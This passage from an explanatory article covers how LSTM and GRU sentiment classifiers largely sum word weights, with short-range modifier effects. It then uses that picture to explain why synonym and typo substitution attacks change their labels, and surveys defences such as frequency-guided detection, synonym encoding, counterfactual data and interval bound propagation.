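Multiplying a word's vector by $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives the change that the word causes in the hidden state. The dot product of this change with $\ell_1$, a left eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$, gives a single number for each word, the component of the change along the slowest direction.

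Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated this projection for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, which they chose using the weights of a separate word-count classifier. Positive and negative words had large projections with opposite signs, and neutral words had projections near zero. This was true at every fixed point along the line, so a word such as "delicious" pushes the state in the positive direction whether the review so far has been favourable or unfavourable.

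If we ignore the faster directions, the final logit is approximately

$$\text{logit} \approx a + \sum_i \lambda_1^{k_i} \, (w^{\top} r_1) \, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the input projection of word $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of words after it. The vector $r_1$ is the direction of the line, so $w^{\top} r_1$ converts a distance along the line into a change in the logit. The constant $a$ accounts for the starting point and the classifier's bias. Since $\lambda_1$ is almost 1, the formula is close to a plain sum of one number per word.

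In an invented example, "cold" lowers the logit by 0.6, "lovely" raises it by 1.1, and the other words in "the soup was cold but the staff were lovely" have no effect. If $a$ is zero, the logit is about +0.5 and the label is positive. If 175 words separated "cold" from the end of the review, "cold" would still lower the logit by about 0.5. An edit changes the label if it moves the logit across zero.

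*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes an earlier test on the Treebank that also pointed to individual sentiment words. The test erases one word at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct label changes. Words such as "loved" and "greatest" had the largest effect on the LSTMs, especially the BiLSTM. The input projection explains how the influence of these words reaches the end of the review.

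Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that one step of the linearised network approximates one step of the real LSTM with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulate over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM did. By contrast, a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. A weighted sum therefore describes the main mechanism well, but the linearised network doesn't reliably predict the LSTM's score for a particular review.

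The same mechanism appeared in almost every network examined, across four kinds of recurrent network and three collections (Yelp, IMDB and the Treebank). *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of research on neural computation, reports that networks trained on the same task typically have the same arrangement of fixed points, even when their weights are very different.

### How "not" and "extremely" change the words after them

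A plain sum can't handle "not bad" because it adds a fixed value for each word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that another mechanism handled negation, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later found one. They mainly studied a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has fewer gates than an LSTM and no separate cell state, and then repeated the central parts of the analysis on an LSTM.

They began with an artificial language in which they knew the correct sentiment of each text. It had five ordinary words with values from −2 to +2, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the values of the next four. They trained networks to keep a running total of sentiment over random 50-word texts. A trained network gave +1 for "good", +2 for "extremely good" and −1 for "not good".

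These networks stored the sentiment total on a line attractor, as expected. The modifiers "extremely" and "not" pushed the state off the line, where it stayed for one word after "extremely" and four words after "not". During that time, words had a different effect on the total. When the researchers removed the part of the state that had moved off the line, the modifiers no longer changed the effect of the words after them.

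In real reviews, nobody had marked the modifier words in advance. For each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started the GRU on the line, fed in the word, and measured how much the network's response to the next word had changed:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)$$

Here $h^*$ is the starting state on the line and $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state after the candidate word. Most words changed the response very little. Those with a large effect included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and some less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "worst".

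The change in the next word's effect on the logit is $w^{\top} \Delta J^{\text{inp}} v$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated this change for 100 positive and 100 negative words after each modifier. It was close to zero after "the". After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", positive words became less positive and negative words less negative, or even positive.

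The network adds this correction to the word's usual effect instead of multiplying the effect by −1, so "not awful" doesn't have to be as positive as "awful" is negative. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that this agrees with earlier linguistic work, in which an additive model fit negation better than a multiplicative one.

Nearly all the modifiers pushed the state into the same plane, and its two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in their pushes. Negators were on one side of the plane and intensifiers on the other. The push faded with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The network also used the faster-fading direction for short fixed phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars", in which the number affects only the word immediately after it.

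Suppose, as an invented example, that "bad" normally lowers the logit by 1.0, and that "not" adds a correction of +1.3 to the next word. In "not bad", the word "bad" then raises the logit by 0.3. In "not in any way bad", three words separate "not" from "bad". If the correction decays with a time constant of 2.6 words, it has shrunk to 0.41 by the time the network reads "bad", which now lowers the logit by 0.59. A human reader would understand both phrases in much the same way.

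By Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's average time constants, only about 2% of a modifier's effect remains in the faster direction after ten tokens, and about 10% in the slower one, although they describe the effect as lasting for tens of tokens. It varies somewhat between words, but for most purposes the effect is limited to the same sentence.

To test whether the network relies on this mechanism, the researchers removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. The GRU then responded to "This movie is not awesome" much as it did to "This movie is awesome", although it still kept its running total. Its accuracy on the full test set fell about as much as when they shuffled the words of each review, which lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Much of the accuracy the GRU gains from word order therefore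 seems to come from these modifier effects.

Many of the same words acted as modifiers in the LSTM. They pushed its state off the line into a similar plane and changed the effects of later words in similar ways. The figures of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens come from the GRU alone. Both networks read only from left to right, whereas many of the networks in the attack experiments were BiLSTMs. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo predict that in the backward half of a BiLSTM, some words would modify the effects of the words before them, but they did not test this.

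### Extra weight for opening and closing words

The GRU also gave extra weight to both ends of a review. Its initial state, before it reads any words, is learned in training. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expected this state to lie on the line, but found it far away, in the region the network enters after reading "extremely". The network therefore treats the first few words of every review as if they followed an intensifier. Removing this effect lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

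The last 20 or so words of a review get extra weight for a different reason, which is that the review ends before their initial effect fades. A word such as "awesome" has a large immediate effect on the logit that shrinks to its lasting value over about 50 tokens. Two directions, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, produce the temporary part of the effect. When the researchers added 50 blank tokens to the end of each review to let this part fade, the GRU made only 20 more errors, a loss of 0.05 points of accuracy.

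Both position effects exist but barely affect the GRU's overall accuracy. In the Amazon network, the last word mattered far more. Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review and compared a classifier that used only the network's last state with one that used the average of all its states. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Test reviews | Last state | Average state |
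|---|---|---|
| Treebank, unchanged | 91.8 | 88.0 |
| Treebank, one positive word added | 52.2 | 89.1 |
| Treebank, one negative word added | 72.2 | 89.0 |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| IMDB, one positive word added | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| IMDB, one negative word added | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| IMDB, ten positive words added | 50.3 | 89.7 |
| IMDB, ten negative words added | 53.2 | 92.7 |

Roughly half of the Treebank sentences are positive, so an accuracy of 52.2% means that adding one "Wonderful" made the last-state classifier label nearly every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" changes a review's meaning, so these edits are not meaning-preserving, but they show how heavily the classifier weights the last word of a short text. This is consistent with what Radford and colleagues suspected, that their network concentrates on the end of a text.

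Averaging the states removes most of this effect. It lowered accuracy on unchanged Treebank sentences by almost four points but raised it slightly on unchanged IMDB reviews.

The difference between the Amazon network and the GRU probably comes from their training. The GRU learned to give one answer at the end of a review, so its training favored preserving early evidence. The Amazon network learned to predict the next byte, for which the latest sentence is usually more useful than the first.

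### How close word counts come

If a recurrent network mostly adds up word values, a model that only adds them up should be almost as accurate. The usual model of this kind is a bag-of-words classifier, which learns one weight per word and ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared this classifier with their recurrent networks, then added to it the effects they had found in the GRU.

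For a word that comes $s$ words after a modifier, the extended model uses the weight

$$\beta + \alpha \, e^{-s/\tau} \, \gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the word's ordinary weight and $\gamma$ is an extra weight that applies only after modifiers. The strength $\alpha$ and the time constant $\tau$ belong to the modifier. This is a simplified version with one set of extra weights. The full model had three, because three terms were enough to reproduce 98% of the variation in the GRU's response after modifiers. It also allowed for 400 modifier words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

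| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| Word counts with opening and closing effects | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| Word counts with modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| Word counts with all of these effects | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |

On Yelp, a classifier that uses only word counts labels more than 93% of reviews correctly. The LSTM makes 23% fewer errors than this classifier, and the GRU makes 35% fewer. Adding modifiers to the word counts closes about four fifths of the gap between the word-count classifier and the GRU, and adding the position effects as well closes about nine tenths. The complete model is more accurate than the LSTM, although it has no hidden state.

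The IMDB results are harder to interpret. The GRU barely beats plain word counts, while the LSTM beats every other model in the table. But in the 2019 experiments by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, word counts scored 88.53% on IMDB and the LSTM scored 86.93%. The LSTM's IMDB score differs by almost five points between the two papers, which share two authors, so the ranking may not be reliable. On the Treebank, the LSTM's lead over word counts in the 2019 experiments was only 0.35 points, or about six sentences.

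Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models work the same way, since they could make their errors on different reviews. The evidence for the GRU and LSTM is stronger because it also includes the fixed points and the experiments that removed parts of the state. Together, these results show that a recurrent sentiment classifier mostly computes a weighted sum of the words in a review, with a short-range correction for modifiers. The mechanisms found so far combine separate sentences into an overall judgement only by adding up their words.

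### Star ratings, voice commands and language models

A single running total is enough for two labels, but not for star ratings. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, to predict the ratings of Yelp and Amazon reviews. In a GRU trained to predict Yelp ratings from one to five stars, the approximate fixed points formed a plane instead of a line, and two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variance in the hidden states.

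The two directions corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity. Tracking both lets the network distinguish one "horrible" from several uses of a milder word such as "poor", which a single total could not do. It also lets "okay" count as evidence for three stars. In a two-way classifier, such a word can only raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of directions a network would need from word counts in the training data, before examining any network. For categories with no natural order, such as news topics, a network with $N$ categories usually needed $N-1$ directions. The line attractor in a two-way sentiment classifier is the simplest case of this rule. It appears because telling two labels apart requires only one number, so it doesn't show that the network has reduced everything it knows about opinions to a single scale.

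Recurrent networks don't always classify text by keeping a running total. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied the same fixed-point search to networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or checking the weather. They found a small number of separate fixed points rather than a continuous line or surface. One GRU had five stable points and seven saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

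As one of these networks reads a request, its state moves outward from the centre towards one of seven clusters. The requests are short, and a few words such as "play" and "playlist" are usually enough to determine the cluster, so the network has to balance less evidence than it would over a long text. The networks were also very small, with 10 to 20 units in most experiments. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues cite the line attractor as the established result for sentiment and did not retest it.

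Research on large language models has found a similar sentiment direction, but this direction leaves much more unexplained. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, took 221 simple events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They generated a positive and a negative version of each in four tones and for four kinds of reader, which made 3,536 texts. They then measured how the internal states of Llama, Mistral and Gemma differed between the positive and negative versions.

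For every tone and audience, the average of these differences pointed in almost the same direction as the one found in the training examples, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. But for an individual pair of texts, that direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared size of the difference. Part of the rest depended consistently on tone and audience. In Llama, the researchers could use that part to change the tone of generated text while keeping the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

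This does not contradict the results for LSTM classifiers, which are trained for a different task. Storing whether a complaint was formal or casual does not help a classifier trained only on positive and negative labels, but a language model needs that information to continue the text in a suitable style. The Amazon network of Radford and colleagues was also a language model, which may be one reason so many of its units carried information about sentiment.

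Negation also works differently in at least one large language model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction approximately separates the internal states for affirmative and negated statements by the 11th layer, and that later layers contribute little. Simple addition does not explain how the model handles negation. In the recurrent networks, by contrast, "not" temporarily shifts the network's state, and its effect on a later word depends on how many words separate them.

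## Why a harmless swap moves the total

If a network labels a review mainly by adding up its words, a swap that a reader considers harmless can still change the sum. Let $v(w)$ stand for the weight of word $w$, the amount that it adds to the logit. Leaving aside modifier words and position in the review, the logit is roughly

$$\text{logit} \approx b + \sum_t v(w_t)$$

where $b$ is a constant and the sum covers every word.

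### From one swap to a changed label

Replacing $w$ with a substitute $s$ takes $v(w)$ out of the sum and puts $v(s)$ in, so the logit changes by $v(s) - v(w)$. The effects of several swaps add up. If a positive review has a logit of $m$, its label turns negative once

$$\sum_j \big(v(w_j) - v(s_j)\big) > m$$

where the sum covers only the swapped words. The number $m$ is the review's margin.

In a made-up example, a review has a logit of +2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability of positive. An attack replaces fifteen words with substitutes whose weights are each 0.15 lower. One swap alone would lower the probability only to 86%, but all fifteen lower the logit by 2.25, to −0.25. The label changes to negative at the fourteenth swap, when the logit falls below zero.

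The swaps must also move the logit in the same direction. If each of the fifteen were equally likely to raise or lower the logit by 0.15, the label would change only if all fifteen lowered it, a 1 in 32,768 chance. This fits Kuleshov and colleagues' Yelp experiment, in which random substitutions did far less damage than chosen ones.

An attacker can change more words in a long review, so each swap needs to move the logit less. If the rules allow changes to 20% of the words, a 100-word review has room for 20 swaps, which must move the logit by an average of 0.10 each to overcome a margin of 2.0. A 229-word review has room for 45, which need to average only about 0.04. Real swaps can move the logit much more than this, as in the "terrible acting" review that Alzantot and colleagues edited, where each swap moved it by about 0.33.

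A typo that produces an out-of-vocabulary word is also a swap, because a word-level network replaces that word with UNK. UNK has nearly the same weight whichever word $w$ was misspelled, so the logit changes by $v(\text{UNK}) - v(w)$. If UNK's weight is about zero, misspelling "superb" removes that word's whole contribution, while misspelling a neutral word barely changes the logit.

Typos can therefore lower the sum only to what the negative words and the constant contribute, even if they hide every positive word. A synonym can lower it further because it can have a negative weight of its own. This may be one reason synonym searches often leave a BiLSTM with much lower accuracy than DeepWordBug's typos did, although the collections and the rules also differ. This limit on typos doesn't apply to a character-level network, in which each misspelling has its own weight.

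### Do the attacked networks work this way?

The link between the sum and the attacks is an inference, because no group here studied both in the same network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined the inside of their networks but ran no attacks. The groups that ran attacks used different networks and did not look for fixed word weights inside them.

Results from Jia and colleagues support the link indirectly. They also attacked a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors of a review and passes the result through a small network. Its accuracy on IMDB fell to 9.6%, compared with 6.9% for their LSTM. A classifier that ignores word order was almost as fragile, so the fragility doesn't require anything peculiar to recurrent networks.

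The closest thing to a direct test is Jia and colleagues' error analysis, but it used a convolutional network, not an LSTM. Some labels changed after only a couple of swaps. A review whose writer had "finally found a movie worse than" another went from negative to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Another review's label changed only after 15 swaps, including those that turned a creature that "looked very cheesy" into one that "seemed supremely dorky". A sum would produce this mixture, since reviews differ in their margins and in the substitutes available.

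In 92% of these errors, the network was more than 70% confident in the correct label before the swap, a margin of at least 0.85. Small margins therefore can't explain most of the failures. After training with interval bounds, only 14% of the remaining errors started from predictions that confident. This drop would follow from the sum if training makes the weights of neighbouring words more alike, because swaps could then overcome only small margins.

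Simple searches also do well, as expected if the classifier's score is roughly a sum of word contributions. When Ren and colleagues replaced words in text order, the attack was almost as effective as PWWS. However, when Zang and colleagues gave a particle swarm the same synonyms as PWWS, it succeeded more often. Some of this gain may come from the order in which PWWS makes its swaps, since the experiment limited the number of changes. The rest would have to come from interactions between words, which the sum leaves out.

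The modifier words that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo identified are one known source of interactions between words. Replacing "very", for example, changes the contribution at that position and those of the words after it.

### Why synonyms have different weights

Training sets a word's weight from the labels of the reviews in which the word appeared. Its dictionary meaning plays no direct part. The simplest estimate, for a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. The counts here are invented:

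| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Estimated weight | After one more negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| found | 1,000 | 1,200 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| discovered | 60 | 40 | +0.41 | +0.38 |
| unearthed | 3 | 1 | +1.10 | +0.41 |

The weights of "found" and "discovered" differ by 0.59 because reviewers in this imaginary collection tend to write "discovered" about films they like. The pattern is real, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular reviewer liked a film. The weight of "unearthed" is mostly due to chance, since one more review would cut it by more than half.

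An LSTM learns its weights jointly instead of counting each word separately, but it too has little evidence about rare words. If training also adjusts the word vectors, it adjusts a rare word's vector only a few times, so the vector stays close to its starting value. In networks that start from random vectors, the weight of a rare word can therefore be largely accidental.

Pretrained vectors such as GloVe give the network a better start, but they can place "good" and "bad" close together. To separate them, the network has to respond strongly to the small difference between their vectors, so it also responds strongly to small differences between synonyms.

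As an invented example, suppose "good" and "bad" differ in only one direction, with "good" at +0.10 and "bad" at −0.10. To give them weights of +1.0 and −1.0, the network must multiply positions in this direction by 10. If "decent" is at +0.04, its weight is +0.4, so replacing "good" with "decent" lowers the total by 0.6. This may partly explain why counter-fitted vectors, which keep antonyms apart, seemed to protect Garg and Ramakrishnan's BiLSTM.

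The same closeness can put opposites on an attacker's list of synonyms. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack that replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a sentence about a character study. A classifier should change its score after that edit. The paper therefore allows changes to only 10% of the words and rejects substitutes that change the part of speech or make the text much less probable. Its reader study found that the remaining edits preserved the label. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues still define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a set distance in a vector space, so the quality of the list depends on the vectors.

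### Substitutes are usually rarer words

If rare words have unreliable weights, successful attacks should often use rare substitutes. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the training data. Their LSTM had 83.1% accuracy on IMDB and 85.2% on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

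Mozes and colleagues ran the genetic attack, PWWS and two simpler searches. Both simpler searches choose at random which words to replace. One then picks a random WordNet synonym, while the other picks the synonym that changes the classifier's confidence most. The typical counts below are converted from the mean logarithms in their paper. The last column gives the LSTM's accuracy after a program replaced rare words in the edited reviews with common synonyms.

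| Reviews and search | Typical count, replaced word | Typical count, substitute | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random synonym | 2,000 | 33 | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| IMDB, most damaging synonym | 2,000 | 16 | 3.2% | 71.6% |
| IMDB, genetic | 490 | 22 | 1.2% | 54.9% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 600 | 33 | 1.6% | 57.1% |
| Treebank, random synonym | 220 | 7 | 73.4% | 80.5% |
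| Treebank, most damaging synonym | 220 | 10 | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| Treebank, genetic | 74 | 7 | 21.3% | 61.1% |
| Treebank, PWWS | 120 | 15 | 28.6% | 67.2% |

In the genetic attack on IMDB, the replaced words were typically about 22 times as common as their substitutes. Substitutes that never occurred in training explain little of this gap, since excluding them raises the typical count for substitutes only from 22 to 27. They matter more on the Treebank, where excluding them raises the count from 7 to 22.

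The table also shows that rarity alone does not make a substitute harmful. Randomly chosen synonyms were far rarer than the words they replaced, yet the LSTM still classified 64.7% of IMDB reviews correctly. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so almost any program that swaps synonyms will make a text's vocabulary rarer.

The two simple searches give a better test because they choose positions in the same way. Among substitutes that occurred in the IMDB training data, random synonyms typically appeared about 80 times, while the synonyms that affected the LSTM most appeared about 25 times. The difference was smaller on the Treebank, where the counts were 45 and 30.

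Mozes and colleagues used the pattern to build a detector called frequency-guided word substitutions. For each word below a set frequency, the program collects WordNet synonyms and nearby GloVe words. It replaces the review's word with the most common of these if the replacement is more common. If the classifier's confidence in its original answer then drops by more than a set amount, the program flags the review as edited. In one Treebank example, PWWS had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the program restored both words.

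For the LSTM, the detector reached an F1 score of 78.0% against the genetic attack on IMDB and 62.8% on the Treebank. F1 is high only if a detector finds most edited reviews and raises few false alarms. Running the correction on unedited reviews raised the LSTM's accuracy by 1.0 point on IMDB and lowered it by 2.9 points on the Treebank.

A simpler correction, which replaced only unseen words, brought the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB back to 10.9% after the genetic attack. The frequency-guided version brought it back to 54.9%. Much of the damage therefore came from substitutes that the network had seen in training, but only rarely. However, the attacks did not account for either correction, and an attacker could look for substitutes that survive the correction.

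When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the original word, the attacks became substantially weaker. The attacks may depend on rare words, or they may have weakened because the rule removes many candidate substitutes. This preliminary experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Merging synonyms

Given the formula, a more drastic remedy is to have $w$ and $s$ share one token, so that $v(s) = v(w)$ and the swap has no effect. *Robust Encodings* did something similar for a word and its typos, and Jia and colleagues considered this remedy for synonyms.

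The chains of neighbours that make repeated swaps risky also make it difficult to give neighbouring words a shared token. In an invented example, if "good" shares a token with "decent", and "decent" with "passable", then all three share the same token. The 19,122 connected words, including "excellent" and "terrible", would therefore all share one token.

This giant class would hold about three quarters of the words an attacker could replace. A classifier with this vocabulary would resist every allowed swap but couldn't tell an excellent film from a terrible one.

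*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) avoids the giant class by merging words in order from most to least common. A word without a token takes the token of its nearest neighbour that has one. If no neighbour has one, the word becomes a new token. The program then gives the same token to any of the word's ten nearest neighbours that lack one and are within a distance of 0.5.

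Classes never merge once they exist. If "good" and "bad" each start a class early, later words can join either class but can't connect the two. As a result, some neighbouring words fall into different classes, and swapping them can still change the score. The method also tends to replace rare words with common ones, as the correction by Mozes and colleagues does. Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks that included an LSTM and a BiLSTM, and report almost unchanged accuracy on unedited text.

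### Rewriting a review to reverse its opinion

Synonym attacks change a review's words but preserve its opinion. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, instead paid workers to reverse the opinion in about 2,500 IMDB reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

Some edits replaced a positive or negative word or a rating. One worker changed a "worst" scene to the "wildest" and three stars to eight. Other edits were harder to represent by adding up word scores. One changed a fantastic world to one that was "supposed to be fantastic", which leaves the positive word in place. Another worker put quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic.

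Kaushik and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on different mixtures of original and rewritten reviews. The model classifies each review using the largest value of each hidden unit over all positions, rather than the last state or an average. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 62.5 | 89.1 |
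| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 88.7 | 79.5 |

After training on 1,700 original reviews, the BiLSTM did little better than guessing on the rewritten ones. Given the two accuracies in the first row, it classified both versions correctly for between 35% and 56% of the test pairs. Training on 19,000 original reviews narrowed the gap between the two accuracies but did not close it.

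A sum of word scores can fail this test because most of the words stay the same. If the unedited words add up to +0.8 and the edited words move from +0.5 to −0.5, the total falls from +1.3 to +0.3 and the predicted label stays positive. To see whether unedited words carry such evidence, Kaushik and colleagues removed the passages that workers had edited and trained the BiLSTM on what was left. It reached 60.2% accuracy on the original test reviews, so the remaining text helped predict the label even though it was compatible with either opinion.

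The paper lists some of the irrelevant words for linear classifiers, not for the BiLSTM. Those classifiers counted "romantic", "my", "both" and "lives" as positive, and "horror", "minutes", "script" and "your" as negative. A film's genre can predict its ratings in a collection without expressing anyone's opinion. Replacing such a word can change the total without changing the opinion.

In *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, Chen and Ji (2019) studied an LSTM using LIME, a program that estimates each word's weight in a single review. LIME removes words from the review at random, records the classifier's answers and fits a weighted sum to them. In the paper's introductory example, two neural classifiers both labelled a sentence positive. The most influential words were "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" for one classifier, and "a", "moving" and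 "can" for the other.

Chen and Ji then checked the most influential words against a dictionary of sentiment. A correct prediction passed if the words' overall sentiment matched it. A wrong prediction could also pass if the words had no sentiment. The LSTM passed on 78% of IMDB reviews and 64% of Treebank sentences. The dictionary is incomplete, so these figures probably overstate the LSTM's reliance on irrelevant words. For a sample of a convolutional network's Treebank predictions, the score was 85% when people judged them and 56% when the dictionary was used.

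Training on both versions of a review should remove the weights on irrelevant words. If "horror" appears in both the original and the rewritten version, it occurs equally often with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label. In the linear classifiers, such words did lose their influence.

Training on a mix of original and rewritten reviews also helped on other collections. The BiLSTM trained on 3,400 mixed reviews scored 82.7% on Amazon product reviews and 86.2% on Yelp, while one trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 65.9% and 78.0%. The 92.0% on rewritten IMDB reviews is less impressive, because the workers' edits share patterns that let BERT tell rewritten reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. Kaushik and colleagues did not run synonym attacks on the retrained BiLSTM.

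### Rewording a negation

Negation is another test of the additive picture, because a reviewer can express the same judgement with or without "not". Suppose "good" has a weight of +0.8, "bad" has −1.0, and "not" adds −1.0 to the weight of the next word (all invented numbers). "Not good" then contributes −0.2, so changing "bad" to "not good" raises the total by 0.8, although the reviewer still dislikes the product.

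Distance should matter too, because the correction fades within a few words. In "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", five words separate "don't" from "interesting". At the GRU's average rates of decay, only 15% to 31% of the correction would remain. In "it is not interesting", the full correction would apply. Rule-based programs often give negation a longer range. According to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), they usually apply it up to the next punctuation mark or the end of the sentence.

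In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) examined whether the distance between a negating word and the sentiment word affects classification. They trained four classifiers, including a BiLSTM and a bag-of-words model, on six collections of sentences and gathered 836 test sentences that all four had mislabelled. Among sentences with a negation, the negating word was on average 2.7 words from the sentiment word in the misclassified sentences and 2.5 words away in the correctly classified ones, so they ruled out distance as the main cause of the errors.

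That result doesn't contradict the prediction for long gaps. At both average distances, the GRU would keep between half and three quarters of the correction, so the sum predicts hardly any difference between the two groups. Negations of a whole clause, as in the "I don't think" sentence, made up 8% of the errors and only 3% of the correct cases. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it comes from a handful of sentences.

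There was a much larger difference in whether the negation applied to the words that expressed the sentiment. It did not in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the errors. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. Their selection of sentences may exaggerate the difference. The errors are sentences that a bag-of-words model also gets wrong, and these are likely to include many in which the negation matters, because such a model can't connect "not" with the word it negates.

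*Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) tests rewording more directly. It takes film-review sentences that contain a negation and adds automatically generated paraphrases, most of which don't contain one. The classifier's score on those sentences rose from 93.0 to 94.8. Scores also improved on sentences without a negation, which the paper attributes to mistakes by its negation detector.

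Even explicit training on negation did not make the model reverse the sentiment of every negated phrase. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) describes an LSTM that learned a separate transformation for each negating word. On Rotten Tomatoes sentences, it moved some phrases, such as "not so good" and "not too bad", only as far as neutral. Neutral may be a fair reading of these lukewarm phrases, so this is weak evidence of an error. None of these experiments inserted neutral words between "not" and its target in otherwise identical sentences, which would test the effect of distance more cleanly.

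## Training LSTMs to withstand edits, and proving that they do

The simplest way to protect a classifier from edits is to train it on edited reviews. Alzantot and colleagues tried this with their IMDB LSTM. They ran the genetic attack on the training set, added 1,000 of its successful edits to the original reviews and trained a new network from scratch. The new network labelled nearly all of those 1,000 edits correctly, but it was no more robust than the old one on test reviews.

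### Why more examples are not enough

Jia and colleagues tried a broader approach called data augmentation. For each training review, they added four copies, choosing every word at random from the allowed substitutes. This raised their LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 6.9% to 33.0%. They also trained a convolutional network with between 1 and 64 copies per review, but even 64 did not make it highly robust.

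The median IMDB review has 10^31 allowed versions, so 64 copies are a negligible share. Most random copies also differ from harmful ones because their swaps largely cancel out, so training on them does little to change the weights of individual words. The errors of the augmented convolutional network fit this explanation, since many of them still required many swaps.

Running an attack at every training step would supply more harmful examples, but the genetic attack is too slow for this. Jia and colleagues needed over three hours to attack 1,000 reviews. At that rate, one pass through 25,000 training reviews would take more than three days.

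### Putting a range around every number

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for every value the network computes, wide enough to cover all allowed edits, so it doesn't need to search for the worst one. Jia and colleagues adapted the method from image recognition and worked out the rules for applying it to an LSTM.

The calculation starts with the word vectors. For each coordinate, the program takes the lowest and highest values among a word and its substitutes. An invented example with two coordinates shows the result:

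| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| silent | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| hushed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Range | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

The two ranges define a box that contains all three words, along with points that match no word, such as (0.4, 0.9). The method therefore covers every possible input and some impossible ones.

The program then computes ranges for the gates, each of which applies σ or tanh to a weighted sum. To find the highest possible sum, it uses the top of a range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the highest sum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the lowest is 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7. Among the three actual words, the highest sum is 0.2, for "hushed", so the range is already slightly too wide. Since σ and tanh always rise with their input, the program only has to apply them to the two ends of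 the range. Here σ gives a gate between 0.33 and 0.57.

An LSTM also multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, such as the forget gate and the old cell state. The lowest and highest products always occur at the ends of the two ranges, so the program calculates four products and keeps the smallest and largest. Suppose one entry of the network has these ranges:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
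| Forget gate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Old cell state | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Input gate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New content | −0.10 | 0.50 |

For the forget gate and old cell state, the four products are −0.16, 0.48, −0.19 and 0.57, so the range is −0.19 to 0.57. The same calculation for the input gate and new content gives −0.06 to 0.30. Adding the two ranges puts the new cell state between −0.25 and 0.87. If the output gate is between 0.70 and 0.90, the hidden state is between −0.22 and 0.63.

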